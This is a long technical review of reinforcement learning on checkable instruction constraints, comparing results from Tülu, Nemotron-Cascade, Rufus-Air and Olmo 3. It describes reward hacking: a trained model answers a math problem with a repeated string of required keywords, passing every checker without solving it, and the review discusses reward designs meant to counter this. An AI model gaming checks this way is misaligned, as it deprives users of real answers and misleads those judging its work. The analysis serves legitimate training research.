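Another set of runs on Tülu used all 29 IFTrain constraint types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the types from IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25 included, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval types. So much of the IFEval gain seems to be specific to the types in the test, as it was in Tülu 3. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps a model generalise. This experiment gives only limited support for that, because every run included all the IFTrain types, which are closest to IFBench.

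A model can also fail on unfamiliar values of a constraint type it was trained on. Many constraints have a variable, such as the N in "at most N sentences". Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu in three runs, drawing the training values from the same range as the test values, from a wider range that included the test values, or from a range that did not overlap with them. For the sentence limit, the third run trained on values from 20 to 40 and the test used values from 1 to 20.

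The run with no overlap consistently scored lowest on IFEval. The wider range did about as well as the matching range and often better. The low score may reflect a failure to extrapolate, but the sentence example suggests that the training constraints were too easy. Most answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so nearly every rollout meets a limit of 20 to 40, and the model learns little from it. Pyatkin and colleagues did not match the ranges for difficulty, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

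They also left out one category of IFEval constraints at a time. Leaving out length constraints or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out changes of case (such as all capitals) or detectable format (such as JSON) made hardly any difference, and the model still reached 89.65.

This could mean that the model learned to follow case and format constraints by practising other constraints, though the scores by category suggest that it could already follow at least the format ones.

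| Category | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | After IF-RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B base after IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: change of case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| IFEval: detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| IFBench: count | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
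| IFBench: sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |

Tülu started at 94.2 on format, so it had little room to improve there, and it had the most room on length and keywords. The result for case is somewhat better evidence of transfer because the model started lower, at 82.9.

On IFBench, scores improved most in the words group and least in counting. The words group includes the keyword-position constraint, which also appears in IFTrain, and the harder palindrome and word-repetition constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues say that copying improved too, but their breakdown has no score for the copy, ratio or custom groups. The Qwen model scored at least 67 in each of the four groups shown and only 53.7 overall, so it probably did much worse on the other three.

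### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

A constraint checker can supply a reward for reinforcement learning, or it can sort existing responses into good and bad examples for DPO. DPO is simpler to run because the model does not have to generate responses during training. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods using the same prompts and checkers.

For DPO, they collected responses from five models and paired one response that met every constraint with another that broke at least one, which produced pairs for 31,751 prompts. They then ran each method both from Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning and from the same model after its ordinary DPO stage.

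| Starting point | Benchmark | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| After fine-tuning | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| After DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

On IFEval, GRPO beats DPO by about nine or ten points, which is far beyond the noise. From the later starting point, the gap is 54 of the 541 prompts. On IFBench, the gaps are about ten and four prompts out of 300. Pyatkin and colleagues write that GRPO consistently outperforms DPO on both benchmarks. GRPO does score higher in all four comparisons, but the IFBench differences are too small to show that it is any better at teaching models to follow unseen constraints.

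These IFBench scores are also well below the final Tülu model's 44.6. The table is labeled "strict", which could refer to strict scoring or to the set of preference pairs of the same name. If it refers to scoring, the stricter rule accounts for part of the difference.

GRPO could learn from more of the hard prompts than DPO could. DPO needs at least one fully correct response to each prompt, and the five models met all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of prompts. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five. The preference pairs therefore cover mostly easy prompts, and their responses were written by other models. GRPO can learn from a hard prompt when one of the model's own rollouts meets more constraints than another, even if none meets them all. Because the two methods used different training examples as well as different algorithms,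 the experiment compares two ways of using a checker and does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### Starting from base models that reason first

The Tülu model answers without writing a long reasoning trace first. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR to base models, which had not been trained as assistants. For these, they used a chat template with instructions to think first and put the answer in separate tags, and they raised the token limit from 2,048 to 10,240 to leave room for the trace. They also set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty.

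| Model after IF-RLVR | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1) | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 base | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 74.5 | 44.6 |

In all three families, the base model ends up a little lower on IFEval and higher on IFBench. The IFBench gap is 7.8 points for Qwen, just under two standard errors of the difference, and 9.5 points for Llama. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves generalisation to new constraints.

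Reasoning may help with constraints such as "put this keyword in the fourth sentence, as the sixth word". These are hard to meet in one pass because the model has to count while it writes and can't go back. In a trace it can draft a sentence, count the words and try again, and the checker only reads the final answer. Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped with unusual lexical requirements of this kind, although it lowered scores overall. But the models they tested had not been further trained to use their reasoning for constraints. In IF-RLVR, the reward depends on whether the answer passes, so training favours traces that help the model comply.

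But the comparison changes several things at once. The instruction-tuned models used their own chat templates, with no instruction to reason, and had different earlier training. The token limit and the KL penalty may also have differed. A fair test would train the same base model with and without the reasoning template, but Pyatkin and colleagues do not report one.

One of their other experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mix of single-turn prompts and conversations in which the user asks for a rewrite. Its single-turn IFBench score reached 54.8, slightly above the 53.7 of the base model that reasoned, though its IFEval score fell from 89.1 to 86.6. So a change in the data had about as large an effect on IFBench as the whole switch to a reasoning base model. (Training on the rewriting conversations alone was a poor choice for single-turn prompts,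 cutting IFBench from 45.9 to 34.7.)

These experiments give a reason to doubt that writing a reasoning trace necessarily makes a model worse at following constraints. They don't show that IF-RLVR can restore constraint following after Math-RLVR, because none of these base models had first been trained to reason on math.

### The cost to the Tülu model

The Tülu run is the best place to look for side effects, because the same tests exist for the model before and after training.

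| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR | Finished Tülu 3 8B, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 82.4 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 | 87.6 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.0 |

The gains are far larger than in Tülu 3's own RLVR stage. IFBench rises by 19.1 points, or about 57 of the 300 prompts, and near-duplicates in the training set are unlikely to account for all of that. Still, the model fails more than half the prompts. (The introduction to the paper gives a slightly higher IFBench score of 45.9 for this model, but the tables have 44.6.)

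The loss on GSM8K is about the size of the standard error, so the run did little measurable harm to school-level math. However, Tülu 3's mixed stage had gained 3.3 points from the same starting point, and a developer who uses the last stage only for constraints gives up that gain. GSM8K is also easy for reasoning models, and its problems have no constraints, so it doesn't test whether the model can solve competition problems or obey a format while solving one. The loss of 2.3 points on MMLU is more likely to be real, because that test has around 14,000 questions.

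By far the largest drop is on AlpacaEval 2, where the score fell by more than a third. Most of the benchmark's requests have no checkable constraint, so the model seems to have become a worse assistant even when it had no constraint to obey. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight, which understates a drop of this size.

The Qwen2.5-7B base model looks much worse. After IF-RLVR it scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 15.3 on GSM8K, 59.4 on MMLU and 26.0 on BBH. These scores are not a fair measure of damage, because the model had never learned to act as an assistant and Pyatkin and colleagues had no chat template with which to test it before training. Some of the low scores may reflect answers in a format the tests did not expect. Still, the base model's 53.7 on IFBench is of limited value, because its AlpacaEval 2 score shows that it learned to meet constraints without becoming useful to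 a person who wants an answer.

### An answer made of keywords

One of the published outputs is an extreme example of this. The prompt is a math problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and can sell 25 more pots for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest daily profit. The answer must also use the word "interview" at least five times, be at least 972 words long, include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections.

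The problem takes a few lines to solve. If the shop cuts the price by x yuan, its profit is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which reaches a maximum of 10,404 yuan when x is 19.6. The model repeated the required words in bold, "call implement physical shoulder interview interview", over and over and never gave this answer.

That cycle has six words, so 162 repetitions come to exactly 972 words. By then the text contains "interview" 324 times, all four keywords and far more than six highlighted passages. A program would pass it on all four constraints. Repetition can satisfy them together because three set a minimum and no maximum, and the other only requires certain words to appear. An honest solution would have to pad a short calculation to 972 words and mention a shoulder and an interview, and it would earn no more reward.

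This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem and does not show how often such answers occur. For a broader measure, Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, judging each answer against the prompt with its constraint removed. On both benchmarks, the model met more constraints after IF-RLVR but received lower ratings.

Some of that drop comes from obeying the constraints, not from reward hacking. If a user asks for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, any answer that complies will read badly to a judge who doesn't know about the rule. The lower rating combines the quality lost by doing what the user asked with the quality lost by neglecting the request. One way to separate them is to compare the quality of answers that all pass the same check. Researchers returned to measuring lost quality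 in 2026.

The balance between request and constraint also varies among four models that Pyatkin and colleagues examined but did not train for this paper. Meeting constraints correlated most positively with the judge's ratings for Tülu 3 70B and most negatively for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They take this to mean that the Qwen model tends to put the constraint ahead of the request.

### Adding a preference model to the reward

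To discourage such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second source of reward, the preference model from Tülu 3, which scores how good a response is in general. If V is the reward from the constraint checkers and S is the preference score, the final reward F is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

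They chose the threshold of 7 because it is close to the preference model's average score over a large set of responses. With one constraint, a response that satisfies it earns 2 if its preference score is above 7 and 0.5 otherwise. A response that fails the constraint earns 0 regardless of its preference score.

Consider four rollouts on such a prompt. One passes with a sensible answer, another passes with a string of keywords, and two fail.

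| Rollout | Reward from checker alone | Advantage | Reward with preference model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, sensible answer | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.68 |
| Passes, string of keywords | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.76 |

With the checker alone, training reinforces the keywords as strongly as the sensible answer. With the preference model, it pushes the keywords down slightly.

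This only works if at least one rollout both passes and scores above 7. If two rollouts pass with strings of keywords and two fail, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as they would be without the preference model. The discount on bad passing answers therefore has no effect on prompts where the model has not yet found a decent answer that passes.

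If V is the number of constraints met, the preference score also matters less as constraints are added. On the flower-shop prompt, a string of keywords that meets all four constraints would earn 3.5. A good solution that meets three would earn 4, but one that meets two would earn only 3.

After 1,100 training steps, the Tülu model trained this way scored as follows:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
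|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With the preference model's score, the model's AlpacaEval 2 result fell by 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 without it. But the model gained less than half as much on IFEval and only about a quarter as much on IFBench. Its IFBench score is higher than the finished Tülu 3 model's by the equivalent of about three prompts, and that model trained with one constraint per prompt and no preference score. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the new model as slightly lower on instruction following, which is hard to reconcile with its scoring nearly 15 points below the earlier model on IFBench, the benchmark they built to measure instruction following.

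Shorter training may explain some of the difference. The standard runs took about 2,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, while this one took 1,100 steps with eight. A model trained for less time would probably gain less on constraints and lose less elsewhere, whatever its reward. Pyatkin and colleagues do not report a constraint-only run with the same number of steps and rollouts, which would show how much the preference model contributed.

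## Nemotron-Cascade: instruction-following training as one stage in a sequence

Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraints alone, and none of their models had first learned to reason on math. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, released in December 2025, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA made constraint rewards one stage in a longer pipeline for reasoning models, after preference training and before math and code. The paper gives scores after every stage, so we can see what each kind of training improved and what it worsened.

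### One kind of reward at a time

Wang and colleagues began with the Qwen3 base models at 8 and 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on long reasoning traces from stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Five stages of GRPO followed:

1. Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 pairs of better and worse responses, scores each final answer.
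2. IF-RLVR, with rewards from constraint checkers.
3. Math-RLVR. For the 8B models, the cap on response length rises from 24,000 to 40,000 tokens.
4. Code. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
5. Software engineering. The reward depends on how closely a proposed bug fix resembles the one a human wrote.

The team used separate stages partly because some domains take much longer to check than others. A program can compare two math answers almost instantly, while testing one batch of generated code took about seven minutes even after the team sped it up. In a mixed batch, the math results would have to wait for the code results. Separate stages also let the team choose a response length and sampling temperature for each domain. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on most of its checkable tasks together to prevent regressions. Ai2 also combined math, code,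 chat and constraints when training Olmo 3.

Training in sequence risks catastrophic forgetting, in which each stage erases what the previous one taught. Wang and colleagues give four reasons to expect little of it. First, the model trains on its own rollouts, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the training data as long as it remains useful. Second, reinforcement learning rewards outcomes and does not force the model to reproduce particular text. Third, the rewards in different domains mostly agree. Less rambling, for example, helps in nearly all of them. Fourth, they kept the prompts of different stages separate and ordered the stages from general to specialised.

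The first of these reasons is weaker than it sounds for constraints such as a word limit or a ban on commas, because nothing in the math stage rewards following them. The math reward depends only on the final answer and on whether the model switched languages while reasoning, and there is no KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version. If the model still follows such constraints after this stage, it is because the math updates happened not to change that behavior.

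There is also evidence against the general claim. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on chat and math one after the other and found that training on the second domain typically lowered performance on the first. Training on the first could also limit gains on the second. Wang and colleagues themselves expect forgetting when two rewards conflict sharply and the prompts are similar, which describes preference training and constraint training rather well.

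### Scores after each stage

The table tracks the two models that always reason before they answer. IFEval scores are strict and prompt-level. ArenaHard uses difficult open-ended requests, and a judge model compares each response with a reference response. LiveCodeBench (version 6 here) consists of recent programming-contest problems.

| Model and stage | IFEval | IFBench | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
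|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fine-tuned | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| + preferences | 45.5 | 23.9 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| + constraints | 83.3 | 42.1 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| + math | 84.7 | 39.8 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| + code | 83.1 | 41.8 | 85.4 | 88.3 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| + software engineering | 83.7 | 41.4 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 24.3 | 76.9 | 86.9 | 81.1 | 63.1 |
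| + preferences | 56.2 | 25.6 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 |
| + constraints | 81.3 | 40.4 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 | 72.7 |
| + math | 84.3 | 41.0 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 72.4 |
| + code | 81.8 | 41.0 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 74.8 |
| + software engineering | 81.9 | 41.7 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 74.6 |

The gains from the constraint stage last through the three stages that follow it. The 8B model's IFEval score goes from 83.3 to 83.7 and its IFBench score from 42.1 to 41.4, while the 14B model ends slightly higher on both. Scores rise and fall by up to three points along the way, which Wang and colleagues attribute mostly to evaluation noise and the choice of checkpoint. Over the same three stages, the 8B model gains 9.1 points on AIME 2025 and 5.5 on LiveCodeBench.

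This result is more encouraging about Math-RLVR than those of Fu and colleagues, and it comes from much longer training. In their runs on a 1.5B model, hard accuracy was lower with a cap of about 8,000 tokens than with a cap of 1,000. Here the cap reaches 40,000 tokens and the IFEval score does not fall. But Fu and colleagues attached their constraints to math problems, which Wang and colleagues do not test. A model could follow word limits in emails and still break them after 30,000 tokens of algebra. Other researchers could test this with the intermediate checkpoints NVIDIA released for a related 8B model. *Coopshift* (2026) used those checkpoints, along with the base and final models, to study how training changes cooperation between language models.

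Much of the gain from 45.5 to 83.3 reversed a drop caused by the previous stage. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which starts from the same base model, scores 85.0 on IFEval and 34.4 on IFBench. The finished 8B cascade model is no better on IFEval, though it is seven points ahead on IFBench.

### Why preference training lowered IFEval

The preference stage lowered IFEval scores by 20.8 points for the 8B model and 13.6 for the 14B model, but raised ArenaHard scores by 18.2 and 16.2 points. It also improved reasoning, especially on LiveCodeBench, although it used no math or code prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to less verbose and repetitive text, which leaves more of the token budget for solving the problem.

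Nemotron-Cascade gives two reasons for the drop in IFEval scores. The preference prompts resemble IFEval's prompts, so what the model learns from them carries over to IFEval. The reward model also favours qualities people generally like, which can conflict with a strict constraint. For example, if a user asks for an explanation with no commas, a reward model that mostly judges helpfulness and style may prefer a fluent explanation with commas to a stilted one without them.

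This account fits the IFEval result but doesn't explain why IFBench scores did not fall. The fine-tuned models passed only about 24% of IFBench prompts, and these may have been the ones whose constraints a normal good answer would satisfy anyway. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't examine which constraints the models stopped obeying. They suggest that a stronger reward model, able to judge constraints as well as style, would reduce the conflict.

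The conflict also ran in the opposite direction in early experiments. A reward from the constraint checkers alone lowered ArenaHard scores, much as it had lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores for Pyatkin and colleagues, because a badly written answer earns the full reward if it passes the checks. Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the drop, so it is hard to judge how much their two remedies helped.

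### A reward that combines the check and the preference score

For the models that always reason, Wang and colleagues added the preference score to the reward for passing. If C is the checker's result (1 or 0) and S is the score from the 72B reward model, the reward for rollout i is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \operatorname{sigmoid}(\hat S_i) & \text{if } C_i = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } C_i = 0 \end{cases} \qquad \hat S_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}$$

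The mean and standard deviation come from the group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A passing response whose preference score is one standard deviation above the group's average earns 1 + 0.73, or 1.73. A passing response one standard deviation below the average earns 1.27. A failing response earns 0 regardless of its preference score.

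Consider a group of four, in which two rollouts pass and two fail, and each pair has one good and one poor response:

| Rollout | Preference score | Reward from checker alone | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, good answer | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1.73 | +1.28 |
| Passes, poor answer | −1 | 1 | +1 | 1.27 | +0.68 |
| Fails, good answer | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |
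| Fails, poor answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |

The combined reward favours the good answer, but it still reinforces the poor one that passed, about half as strongly. The threshold reward that Pyatkin and colleagues tried slightly discouraged the poor answer in a group like this, but it gave all passing answers below the threshold the same reward. The sigmoid version ranks them, so a barely acceptable answer earns more reward than a string of keywords even when neither is good.

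The preference score does not help when only one rollout passes, because GRPO's rescaling then gives that rollout the same advantage whatever its score. This is most likely to happen on prompts with many constraints.

The combined reward works better when every rollout passes. The checker alone would then provide no training signal, but the preference scores still separate the rollouts, and responses one standard deviation above and below the average get roughly +1 and −1. As the model learns to satisfy the constraints, training can therefore shift towards improving answers that already comply. This may not have happened in practice, because Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts with no training signal. If the filter was based on the checker's results, it would have removed these groups.

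During the constraint stage, ArenaHard fell by only 3.6 points at 8B and 2.9 at 14B, while IFBench rose by 18.2 and 14.8. By comparison, when Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference score to their Tülu run, the run kept only about a quarter of the IFBench gain. But the two experiments differ in nearly everything else, including the model, the reward model and the amount of training, so the better result can't be attributed to the formula alone.

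The training data also favoured both constraint benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench. Wang and colleagues used about 100,000 prompts with constraint types from IFEval. They then used Pyatkin and colleagues' data, which includes IFTrain constraints that nearly duplicate some of those in IFBench.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a related design for another reasoning model. The reward for instruction-following prompts is a preference score gated by the constraint check. Training on chat and instruction following comes last, after the rest of the model's reinforcement learning.

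### Training the constraints without reasoning

NVIDIA also trained a unified 8B model that can answer with a reasoning trace or without one (non-thinking mode), depending on a tag in the user's prompt. For this model, Wang and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They ran preference training in both modes, then trained the model to follow constraints only in non-thinking mode. They suspect that the model produces fewer low-quality answers in this mode and so is less likely to game the checker, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

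IFEval in non-thinking mode rose from 50.1 to 90.4, while ArenaHard fell only from 90.1 to 88.0. The gains carried over to thinking mode, where the model answers with a reasoning trace. In that mode, it reached 85.3 on IFEval, and its IFBench score rose from 24.5 to 40.5. The later stages did little to reduce these scores, and the finished model scored 90.2 on IFEval and 40.8 on IFBench.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the unified model strikes a better balance than the one that always reasons, but two details weaken the comparison. The unified model had about 3,000 steps of constraint training and the other about 800, which could explain some of the difference on IFEval. The ArenaHard scores also come from thinking mode, while the constraint training took place in non-thinking mode, so they would not show whether the training made answers given without thinking worse.

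### Shorter traces and the claim of recovery

As a side effect, the constraint stage generally shortened reasoning traces and lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On LiveCodeBench, the unified model used 20% fewer reasoning tokens after the stage and lost only 0.5 points. The 8B thinking model lost 2.8 points on AIME 2025, 1.4 on LiveCodeBench and 2.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 14B model lost nothing on AIME or LiveCodeBench.

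Low entropy could have hindered the math stage that followed, because it makes rollouts more alike and gives GRPO less to learn from. The math stage sampled at a temperature of 1.0, up from 0.6 in the constraint stage, and Wang and colleagues report that training at the higher temperature restored entropy to a normal level. The 8B model then gained 7.9 points on AIME 2025, so it could evidently still learn from math rewards after constraint training.

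Nemotron-Cascade describes most of the reasoning losses as fully recoverable, with later stages improving the scores further. The table alone can't establish that. AIME 2025 fell from 75.1 to 72.3 and then rose to 80.2, but math training would be expected to raise it anyway. If the same math training would have taken the model to 83 without the instruction-following stage, that stage caused a lasting loss of nearly three points, even though the final score is well above 75.1.

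Running the same math training directly after preference training would separate the two. Wang and colleagues did this and write that it "yielded very similar results". If so, the constraint stage did little or no lasting harm to math performance. The math training also seems to bring rather different models to a similar level, since all five 8B checkpoints they applied it to reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps.

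That is evidence of recovery, but it rests on one sentence with no scores. The models may also have ended up level because AIME 2024 scores have little room to rise above 90%. There is no equivalent comparison for code.

Some scores did not fully recover. On ArenaHard, the final score was below the peak reached after preference training, by 4.1 points at 8B and 3.6 at 14B, and most of each drop happened in the constraint stage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exception but do not mention MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where all three models also finished below their scores after preference training. The unified model fell from 77.8 to 74.5 in the constraint stage and recovered only to 75.7. MMLU-Pro has roughly 12,000 questions, so its scores are much less noisy than AIME's. But the 77.8 may have come from an unusually good checkpoint, since the model scored 74.4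 before preference training.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2 moves constraints to the front

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the order three months later. Its model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Constraint training now comes first, followed by a stage that mixes science questions, tool use and structured output. Preference training comes later, and code and software engineering still come last.

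They give two reasons for starting with constraint training. First, it harms the qualities that people prefer, whereas preference training in the new pipeline has a negligible effect on constraint scores, so it makes sense to train on constraints first and repair the harm afterwards. Second, the early stage produces a checkpoint that is very good at following constraints and can later serve as a teacher. Because they expected later stages to restore the quality of the answers, they went back to the plain checker reward and trained in thinking mode, which gave higher IFBench scores.

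This is surprising because Wang and colleagues got "much worse results" in the first report when they trained on constraints before preferences. Yang and colleagues say that the best order depends on the model and that better fine-tuning data had changed how theirs behaved. But they also changed the preference stage. The first pipeline ran it for about 800 steps with no KL penalty, and the second for about 30 steps with a penalty of 0.03. The new reward model also reasons about two responses before scoring them, much as Wang and colleagues had suggested. A shorter stage with a KL penalty would probably do less damage at any point in the sequence. To isolate the effect of order, the team would have to swap two stages and change nothing else, as other researchers have done with math and constraint rewards.

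When Yang and colleagues ran the preference stage in both thinking and non-thinking modes, as in the first pipeline, instruction following still dropped so far that they could not fully restore it. They therefore ran the stage only in thinking mode.

They are also more cautious about forgetting. A well-chosen order reduces it, they write, but does not remove it as the number of training tasks grows. To repair the losses they added a stage called multi-domain on-policy distillation. The model in training writes a response, and a teacher chosen for that kind of prompt assigns a probability to each token the model wrote. The advantage of token t is

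$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, while this method gives each token its own.

The three teachers are earlier checkpoints of the same model. One had been through constraint and mixed training, another had been trained on preferences, and the math teacher is the fine-tuned model from before any reinforcement learning. In a test with math prompts only, the student began at 89.9 on AIME 2025 and reached 92.0 within 30 steps, which Yang and colleagues describe as recovering the teacher's level. This implies that the first two stages had lowered the score by about two points, though that is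 less than one problem on a 30-problem test. On the newer version of ArenaHard, the same method raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while ordinary preference training reached 80.7 after 160.

The IFBench score was 83.1 after the constraint stage and 82.9 in the finished model, even though more training followed than in the first pipeline. But the distillation stage included constraint prompts and a teacher that had been trained on constraints, so the model received further constraint training. The result shows that the whole recipe works, but it is weaker evidence of how well constraint following lasts without such training.

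IF-RLVR does not always shorten reasoning traces. Long constraint training shortened them in the first pipeline, but Yang and colleagues found that it could make the model use far more tokens than everyday constraints need. They gave no reward to responses that ran past the limit. Their first stage used thinking mode and a plain checker, and rewarding a model only for passing can encourage it to draft and recount at length.

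### Rufus-Air: constraints after math and code

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) places constraint training later, after training on reasoning and then code. Three stages of tool-use training follow, and preference training comes last. The starting point was GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters.

Nemotron-Cascade starts with the rewards that are hardest to game, so that the model spends less time training on those that are easier to game. Instruction following comes fairly early, even though a judge model supplies part of its reward. Chang and colleagues argue that the model can already do most of what this stage trains, so it has little opportunity to fool the judge. They report no serious reward hacking.

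The stage used 14,000 single prompts with two to six checkable constraints each, and 13,000 conversations in which a model playing the user revises its instructions and tries to make the assistant slip. A response earns a reward only if it meets every requirement. Chang and colleagues ran 90 steps and compared the result with the checkpoint from the coding stage:

| Benchmark | After code | After constraints |
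|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions) | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The IFBench gain is about 42 of the 300 prompts, well beyond noise. Chang and colleagues conclude that the stage did not reduce reasoning ability, which is fair for the two tests they used, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Repeated runs of AIME 2025 on one earlier checkpoint differed by 4.6 points, so the drop of 1.2 is well within the variation between runs. The rise on GPQA is nearly as uncertain, because two measurements of the same constraint-trained checkpoint gave 71.1 and 73.4.

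An earlier comparison in the report gives more direct evidence on whether reasoning training damages instruction following. The fine-tuned model scored 88.3 on IFEval and 57.8 on IFBench before any reinforcement learning, and 90.5 and 63.8 after reasoning and coding training with no constraint rewards. The two sets of scores may not have been measured under identical conditions, but they show no sign of the loss that Fu and colleagues found in smaller models. As with Tülu 3, the constraint stage improved an ability that was still intact.

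Chang and colleagues also found that constraint training helped more when it followed reasoning training than when it started from the fine-tuned model, particularly on AdvancedIF. They think a model has to reason about complicated instructions before it can satisfy them. They give no scores for the other order, and the model that had reasoning training first also had more training in total.

The final preference stage hardly changed how well the model followed constraints, moving IFBench from 80.0 to 80.7 in the run's own tests. Chang and colleagues chose the stage's data deliberately to keep this effect small. In trial runs, one set of preference prompts noticeably damaged instruction following until they filtered it, and another set also made it worse. They also left instruction-following prompts out of the stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints.

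The published Rufus-Air results don't show whether constraint training made ordinary answers worse, because they first report ArenaHard scores just before preference training, four stages after the coding checkpoint. At that point the model scored 38.6 on the creative-writing part. Preference training raised that to 53.0, still below the 60.3 of the original developer's GLM-4.5-Air. The constraint stage might have contributed to the low score before preference training, as it did in NVIDIA's first pipeline, but so might any of the other stages.

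## Olmo 3: math, code, chat and constraints trained together

Developers can train several skills at once by mixing prompts for them in the same updates. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues did this in *Olmo 3* (2025) to train Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's open reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also ran some single-domain experiments for comparison.

### Four kinds of reward in one run

As in Tülu 3, reinforcement learning comes last, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. The RL data has 104,869 prompts from four domains.

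| Domain | Prompts | Share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 | 29% | 1 if the final answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Constraints | 30,186 | 29% | 1 if the response meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | 22% | Share of test cases passed, or 1 only if all pass (the team tried both) |
| Chat | 21,387 | 20% | A judge model's score between 0 and 1 |

The judge is Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off. It compares the response with a reference answer on some chat prompts and rates it without one on others.

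The constraint prompts come from Pyatkin and colleagues' training set. Each has up to five constraints, drawn from the IFEval and IFTrain types. A response earns a reward only if it meets all of its constraints, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues gave partial credit. This rule makes it more common for all responses in a group to receive the same reward. The training program discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Before training the 7B model, Ettinger and colleagues also tried each prompt eight times and dropped any that the model passed more than five times. They reused the filtered set for the 32B model.

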